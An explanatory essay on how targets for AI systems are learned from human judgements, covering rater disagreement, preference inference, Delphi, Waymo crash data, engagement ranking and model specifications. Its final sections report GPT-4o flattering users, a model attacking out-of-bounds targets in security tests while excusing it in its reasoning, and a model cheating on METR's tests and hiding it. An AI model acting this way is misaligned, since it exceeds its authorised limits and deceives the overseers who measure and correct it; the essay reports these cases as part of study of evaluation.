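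Experts judging work in their own field agree no more often. For *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to compare work from their occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, some of it by people and some by AI models. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If one called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with InstructGPT's.

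Measured agreement also depends on which ratings the researchers keep. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (2025), at least three people rated each pair of answers. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings and dropped pairs for which even those were far apart. This gives a reward model cleaner examples, but agreement among the remaining ratings overstates how much all the raters agreed.

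Raters can also only express preferences among the answers they are shown. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If both candidate answers to a question about family duties take the same liberal view, a conservative rater cannot show that she wanted something else. The researchers therefore collected almost 200,000 comparisons between deliberately varied answers.

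The same agreement rate can describe very different situations. Agreement of 73% could mean that raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, or that they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. In the first case, every pair has a clear majority view, and the best predictor that ignores who is judging matches 84% of individual verdicts. In the second, more than half of the pairs have no majority view, and the best such predictor matches 73%.

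*Diverging Preferences* (Michael Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree. It sorts the causes into unclear requests, differences of taste in style, different views about when a model should refuse, and mistakes. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and style. Reward models usually treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer, but that assumption fits only the disagreements caused by mistakes.

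### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to separate real disagreement between raters from noise in their labels in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). They estimate how often raters contradict themselves, use this to work out each rater's stable opinion, and then compare a system's predictions with those opinions instead of the majority label.

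A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose 66% of the company's managers mark a certain reply "good". When the company shows managers the same replies again a month later, they change their verdict 18% of the time. If each verdict has a probability e of being a slip, two verdicts by the same manager differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and setting this equal to 0.18 gives e = 0.1. If s is the share of managers whose stable opinion is "good", the share of "good" marks is

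0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.66,

so s = 0.7. Some of the apparent disagreement was noise, but 30% of the managers really do think the reply is bad.

A network that predicts "good" for this reply is 100% accurate against the majority's label, 66% accurate against the raw verdicts, and 70% accurate against the managers' stable opinions. The 66% is unfairly low because it counts the managers' slips as the network's errors. On a task of detecting toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues' correction lowered a standard score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the probability that the system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A developer who saw only the 0.95 would think the problem was almost solved, although many users would still disagree with the system's decisions.

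The correction relies on repeated verdicts from the same person, so a manager who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is. If a manager has misread the returns policy, she will make the same mistake both times, and the method will record it as her opinion. The method measures stability, which is necessary for a settled target, but a stable opinion can still be wrong.

### Majority, distribution or individual

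Suppose that, of two replies to a message, 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. Even a perfect predictor of the majority view contradicts the 40% who prefer B. The company can choose among three targets.

| Target | What the network learns | Users who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The majority view | "A is better" | 60% |
| The distribution of views | "60% prefer A" | 60% if it always sends A, 52% if it sends A six times in ten |
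| Each user's own view | "This user prefers B" | Up to 100% |

The majority view suits decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to remove a public comment. But it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one, and it may not be a ranking. Suppose one manager ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it gives each reply a number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then C's can't be higher than A's.

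The distribution of human judgements is a well-defined target even when people disagree. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes a competition, Learning With Disagreements, in which teams predicted how raters' opinions on a text would divide. Learning the distribution shows which cases are close, so the company could send replies automatically when 95% of people agree and pass cases with 60% agreement to a person. It doesn't please more users, since the company must still send one reply in each case.

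Only the third target can satisfy everyone in the example, and it needs far more information. If 1,000 customers supply 40,000 comparisons, the system has an average of 40 for each of them and none for a new customer. If users change their verdict 18% of the time, as the managers did, no system can match more than about 90% of their later choices. Personal targets also fail when one person's preference affects others. Every customer may prefer the reply that promises her a refund, but the company can't adopt that as its policy.

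One compromise is to let somebody choose explicitly whose views count. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict individual raters' verdicts. A developer can then specify a "jury", for example half women and half men, and the system follows that jury's predicted verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the system's classifications changed.

### Eckersley's argument against a single objective

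The circular majority arises because people disagree. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the same trouble can arise within one person's moral views, so that no objective function could satisfy even her. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them uses four conditions, each of which most people find hard to reject:

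- Some population in which everyone is equally and very well off is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone in a population better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to be equal at a level slightly above the worse-off group's.
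- If two equal populations have the same size, the one in which everyone is better off is better.

Suppose wellbeing is measured in points, a life at 3 or less is barely worth living, and Q is the excellent population from the first condition, with everyone at 100. If everyone in Q is raised to 101 and many people are added at 1, the second condition implies that the result is at least as good as Q. If the added group is large enough, the third condition implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2. By the fourth, it would be better for everyone to be at 3. This last population is therefore better than Q, but the first condition makes Q at least as good as any population at that level, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

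Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate medical resources, should not have objective functions in the strict sense. Learning the function from people's choices doesn't help, in his view, because those people have the same conflicting intuitions. He proposes building in uncertainty instead. A system could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, but at least two of the four comparisons would have to be uncertain, since any three settle the fourth. Or it could assign probabilities to possible rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more (1/n for a circle of n steps). The system could then act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

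One reply is to give up a condition, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does when he accepts that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a very happy one. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build a disputed moral view into a machine. Making the system uncertain about the rankings doesn't completely avoid the choice, because the system still has to act. Eckersley admits that any rule for acting on uncertain rankings will sometimes break the conditions. If the system handles its uncertainty by maximising the average score from several objective functions, that average is itself a single objective function.

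The theorem proves that no function agrees with all four intuitions about every possible population, but a function could still agree with them in nearly all the cases a particular system encounters. Replies about cracked kettles, for example, never require the company to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley is right, however, that bureaucracies already make smaller decisions in which such principles conflict, as when a health service weighs the length of some lives against the quality of others. In those cases, the target isn't settled until somebody decides which principle takes priority.

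### Why choices alone do not reveal what people want

Even one person's perfectly consistent choices don't determine a target on their own. Suppose a manager always picks the warmer of two replies. She may want warm replies and choose well, or she may want cold replies and always choose what she doesn't want. The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. At least these explanations always fit:

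| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| R | Her actual planner, biases included |
| −R, the exact opposite | The reverse of her actual planner |
| Nothing at all | She acts as she does regardless of any goal |
| To do exactly what she does | She always does what she wants |

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict every action the person would take in any situation. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, although it usually solves such problems in learning. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning the first explanation into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The last two explanations are among the simplest of all. A realistic account is probably much longer, because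 it has to specify biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and don't prove it. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Their poker example is more realistic than the manager who chooses what she hates. Alice holds a very strong hand, Bob has bet confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites here. Seeing how she reached her decision could reveal which aim she had, but only to someone who already knows which of her thoughts are about the cards and which are about Bob.

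The ambiguity disappears only with an assumption about how people choose. The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*: they usually pick what they want, and make fewer mistakes when they strongly prefer one option. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to train the backflipping robot contains this assumption. If a manager chooses the first of two replies 73% of the time, the formula gives R₁ − R₂ = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A formula for people who tend to choose what they don't want would give −1 from the same data, so the sign depends on the developer's assumption.

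Noisy rationality is a reasonable assumption for comparing replies, but it fails where mistakes are systematic. If tired managers tend to approve whichever reply is longer, a developer using the formula will infer that they want length. The developer can instead model particular biases, or study the mistakes people make in tasks with known goals and assume that they make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they include a view about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

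The reasons for a manager's choices matter if the company wants an assistant that writes better replies than she would approve on a bad day, because it must then distinguish what she wants from her mistakes. They don't matter if the company only wants to predict which reply she will choose, since her choices are then the target.

### Delphi, a predictor of moral verdicts

Moral judgement is a hard test for learning a target from people's verdicts. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a network that takes a short description of an action and outputs a verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

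Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements. Most come from an earlier collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations, and the researchers produced many of the examples by rewording or negating existing ones. Delphi can take context into account. It responds "it's wrong" to killing a bear, "it's okay" to killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" to killing a bear to please a child.

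*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts on 1,000 unseen examples were 92.8% accurate, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Three crowdworkers judged whether each verdict was plausible, and the majority decided. When the researchers instead compared Delphi's verdicts with the recorded labels, they merged "good" with "up to the individual", because the boundary between the two is often unclear. Both measures are generous on disputed cases, since two people out of three can find a verdict plausible without it being the only acceptable one. One of the source datasets also consists of deliberately clear-cut situations.

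The data do contain a strong regularity. Delphi reached 86.9% with just 0.1% of the training examples, about 1,700. This supports the reply that human judgements follow patterns, at least for simple everyday cases.

Users soon found that Delphi gave odd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children "okay" and spending $15 billion "wasteful". Users could also get racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful actions, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

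Jiang and colleagues tested for bias more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Part of the failure therefore came from ambiguous wording, which could describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Delphi, whose data came mainly from educated white Americans, also output "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive.

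Zeerak Talat and co-authors raised a more basic problem than any of these errors. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), their first response, called Delphi "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", where "normative" means that it says how people ought to act. They developed the criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They hold that morality has no such answer, so an average of moral verdicts shows only what a certain population thought at a certain time. Prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in parts of Europe, and a network trained on verdicts from there could learn it. Most people once accepted slavery, and they changed their minds through argument and dissent, which a machine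 that only issues verdicts leaves out.

They conclude that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy". They also point out that the Norm Bank mixes different kinds of judgement. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice and not a moral judgement.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the target more narrowly, as the moral judgements of US participants, and say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority for anyone's decisions. They answer the objection that people disagree too much about morality by citing research in anthropology, psychology and law that also finds wide agreement. They accept that a crowd's verdicts contain prejudices. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they propose correcting verdicts on cases and general principles against each other. One version of Delphi combines the network's verdicts with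 rules such as "do not kill" to find the most consistent overall judgement. It did 3.7% better on provocative questions from the public and 2% worse on the Norm Bank.

The criticism is partly answered by describing the target more narrowly, as what American crowdworkers would say about a sentence. Someone can check that, so Delphi can be a good approximation of it. But to express that target, the output would have to be "most of the people we asked would call this rude" instead of "it's rude", which would also leave the reader free to disagree. The added rules don't solve the problem either, because somebody has to choose them, and Jiang and colleagues had said they trained the system on examples partly to keep researchers' own values out of it.

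### Judging outcomes and pursuing them

General-purpose language models soon gave sensible answers to many moral questions without training material made specifically to teach morality. Matthew Barnett drew a conclusion from this in his 2023 online essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had warned for years that human values are too complex to write down.

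Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of specifying what one wants in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning house, and he has a machine that can bring about any outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be far from the house. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the house, which meets his request exactly. Any extra condition he adds leaves out something else he cares about.

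Barnett argued that developers now had a function that captures most of what the man's request left out. If someone describes the explosion to GPT-4 and asks whether it is a good way to rescue a person, the model answers no, without anyone having had to write out the reasons. A developer can get the model to judge a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett inferred that specifying human values closely enough to judge outcomes is easier than MIRI's earlier writings had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should acknowledge this.

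MIRI's researchers answered that they had never expected a capable AI to misunderstand people. Their main worry was that a system could know what people value and still act on other goals, a point Rob Bensinger had made in the title of his 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett agreed that knowing and caring are different, and said he wasn't accusing MIRI of thinking AIs wouldn't understand human values. His claim was only about how hard it is to obtain a function that judges outcomes well.

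Barnett has a good case for that narrower claim in ordinary situations. A language model's verdicts are a usable proxy for human judgement where people largely agree, and nobody needed a formula to get them. They have the same problems as any human target where people disagree, since the model must either follow some group or report a split. Critics added that accuracy in ordinary situations may not be enough when a very capable optimiser uses those verdicts as its objective, because it would search for outcomes that the model overrates, as smaller systems do with reward models.

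The distinction between judging and pursuing also applies to the kitchen company, where one network can do both. The network may correctly mark a reply as bad for promising a refund the customer isn't entitled to, yet promise that refund itself when answering an angry customer, because its training rewarded replies that customers liked. The company can measure this gap between the network's judgements and its behaviour by having it grade its own replies. Training on those grades can narrow the gap, though overoptimisation can make the grades, like any proxy, unreliable.

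## What deployed systems show

Several companies run systems that millions of people use and whose targets nobody has written down. The developers trained these systems on proxies for those targets. In some cases, researchers have since checked the results against evidence not used in training.

### Driving on city streets

Landgrebe and Smith would accept a self-driving car only with a mathematical proof. Rapaport preferred to compare accidents, and there are now enough driverless miles to do that. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities.

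No formula defines good driving, so Waymo's engineers need proxies for it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a network to copy more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities, then added reinforcement learning with a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Copying alone worked well in ordinary situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding the reward cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. This was research, and the software in Waymo's taxis may differ. The taxis also depend on detailed maps and on staff who can advise a car remotely.

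Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% rarer per mile (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, but its authors work for Waymo.

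The same journal has accepted two newer Waymo studies, one on when crashes happen and one on where, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026). The study of when crashes happen used 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. Human drivers crash most often per mile at weekends and at night, with a peak between midnight and 4 a.m. If taxis do more of their driving at those hours than other cars, comparing them with the average human mile makes them look less safe than they are.

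The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has independently compared automated and human drivers, so far only in a preprint. The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes by different standards. For most of the period, Waymo had to report any contact that might have caused damage, even a scratched bumper, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 automated-vehicle crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

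Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate on the same kinds of road was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
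| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The figure for cyclists has little value because it is based on only three crashes, which are compatible with a Waymo crash rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Results also varied by city. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

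More miles have since narrowed the uncertainty. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect from average human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). The human rate is adjusted upward because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

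Injury rates also make cars that often travel empty look like better drivers than they are. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of automated vehicles from all American operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The rate was 44% in driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The public benefits when a car crashes empty and nobody is hurt, but the lack of injuries isn't evidence of skilful driving.

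Another weakness is that the operators write the crash accounts that researchers read. Jang used a language model to determine from these accounts which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. When Jang used the contact data instead, the result still favoured the automated vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often in such crashes.

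The data on deaths are much more limited. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

Crash rates also measure only part of driving well. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 cases, but none injured anyone, so they do not appear in any crash rate. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because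 of floods. A taxi that stops whenever its software cannot handle a situation may have an excellent crash record but still obstruct other vehicles, including ambulances.

Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers would measure them against how well a person can drive, and their advantage would presumably be smaller.

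On the streets where Waymo operates, its taxis crash less often than people do, although no company has proved its cars safe in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Earlier studies put the crash rate of Waymo and its predecessor at Google 64% and 55% below the human rate, and the latest IIHS figure is 68%. The advantage has lasted while traffic and the company's territory changed, which is evidence against the view that human behaviour changes too quickly for a trained system to cope. It is weaker evidence about any fixed network, because Waymo keeps updating its software.

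Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that Waymo has chosen an easy part of the problem. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the cars use only city roads the company has mapped in advance. The studies also leave out freeways, where the taxis did not carry passengers at the time. Waymo has approximated good driving on a stated range of cases, so its record is not evidence that a machine could drive anywhere a person can.

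Crash rates can also be compared only for companies that publish their mileage. American law requires operators to report crashes but not miles. Waymo, which stayed in business and had good results to publish, releases its mileage voluntarily, so its record is the best documented. Cruise, a former rival, ended driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The IIHS data include 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but without the company's mileage nobody can compute a comparable rate.

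### Ranking posts by engagement

In driving, the proxy and the target mostly match, since almost nobody wants a crash. Social networks have a less reliable proxy. Their operators want to show people posts worth their time, but they measure *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking or replying to a post.

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights it used to rank posts. A network predicted how likely a user was to take each of several actions, and a post's score was the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photograph scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 ≈ 0.18. She has only a 10% chance of liking an infuriating political post but a 2% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.32. The political post ranks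 higher, even if she would rather not have seen it. Twitter also gave large negative weights to complaints, but few people complain about posts that merely annoy them.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked the results against what users said they wanted. They registered their analysis plan in advance. In February 2023, they collected posts for each of about 800 users from two versions of the same feed, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm and one with the newest posts first. The users then answered questions about individual posts.

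Among the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said that such posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. The algorithm was probably good at predicting what users would do, but on politics those predictions were a poor guide to what users wanted.

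The comparison is unusually clean because both feeds came from the same users at the same time. It shows which posts the algorithm promoted, but it does not measure how reading them for months affects users.

Milli and colleagues also estimated the effect of ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side, but it might also contain more posts the user already agrees with. Survey answers are another proxy. They can leave out things users would value on reflection, such as hearing a good argument from the other side, and there is no formula for balancing these against what users say they want.

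### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with users' ratings of a chatbot's replies. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

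OpenAI trains such an update in two stages. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score its own replies. The choice and weighting of these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

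A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Main signal only | 70% main, 30% thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The main signal still scores the honest reply higher and has more than twice the weight of the other signal. But users like praise so much that the flattering reply gets the higher total, so training makes the model more likely to flatter.

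OpenAI had several tests that could have caught the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose not to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

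Most evidence from deployed systems doesn't come from controlled comparisons. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a controlled comparison, but it failed to catch the model's sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies, which had the same fault as the new training signal. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers has many more sources of error, but it counts injuries rather than passengers' ratings.

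OpenAI then changed how it approves updates so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the scores and A/B tests look good. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises this as testing behaviour like any safety risk. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions before release and add tests for flattery.

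OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test for flattery, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o. Early measurements in ChatGPT also indicated that flattery had become 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but they show that once someone has identified a fault, a company can reduce it without a formula for a good reply. So many users complained about losing GPT-4o that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Some of those who complained missed its warmth, and it is hard to say how much of that warmth was flattery.

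### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers have also begun to describe the target in ordinary prose. Anthropic wrote what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. Neither is a formal specification, because a person or a model must interpret words such as "honest" before a program can check a reply against them.

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's rules above the user's requests. A customer therefore cannot cancel the kitchen company's returns policy by asking its assistant. The document also gives examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement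 to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation. This reasoning is close to McDowell's view of kindness.

A text of this kind affects a model only if the developer turns it into training data or rewards. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It has two stages:

- The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
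- The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices, in place of people's, train a reward model.

Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible replies. OpenAI has used a related method called *deliberative alignment*, introduced by Melody Guan and colleagues in a 2024 paper of that name. OpenAI gives a model the relevant safety rules, and the model writes out its reasoning about them before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results. OpenAI then trains the first model on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall and apply them without being shown them.

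In both methods, the proxy is a model's interpretation of the text. This saves a great deal of human labour, and people can read and criticise the text, unlike the numbers in a reward model. But if the grading model misinterprets a principle, the model being trained will learn that misinterpretation.

The GPT-4o update shows that including the right instruction in a specification is not enough. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but two months later the thumbs-up signal influenced the model more than that instruction did.

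*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, has since measured how closely 16 models from six companies follow these documents. A language model wrote prompts to test each of more than 100 statements from the documents, and the developers' own models judged the answers. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, but the true gaps could be larger because a developer's model may share the faults of the model it judges.

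*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for faults in model specifications. Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as helping a business to make money and treating people fairly. Twelve leading models gave markedly different answers to more than 70,000 of them. On requests where OpenAI's own models disagreed strongly, frequent breaches of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other requests. In many such cases, the Model Spec contradicted itself or left the choice open.

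Three language models also judged which answers complied with the Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately, even though the target was written down. Their kappa was 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 for the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the study does not measure how often typical users would encounter this problem.

Clear instructions can fail too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before the model's release in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some attempts, the instructions said that anything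 not on a list was out of bounds, and the model still attacked unlisted targets. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote that an action was out of bounds and then gave an excuse, such as that it was harmless.

The instruction stated the boundary and the model referred to it in its reasoning, so vague wording cannot explain those attempts. The institute cautions that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The rates therefore do not show how often the released product would make such attempts.

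### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra

This kind of disobedience can also spoil measurements of what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

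In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. According to R&D World, METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

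| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because METR then loses its data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The usual rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

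Each task has an automatic score, which is a proxy for whether the model did the work. The proxy was mostly accurate when models were weaker. A model that can find hidden solutions can score highly without doing the work, and people then have to decide what counts as cheating. METR could see the model's written reasoning, which made cheating easier to detect. But OpenAI supplied that access, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Outside evaluators who depend on a developer like this may not be free to report everything they find.

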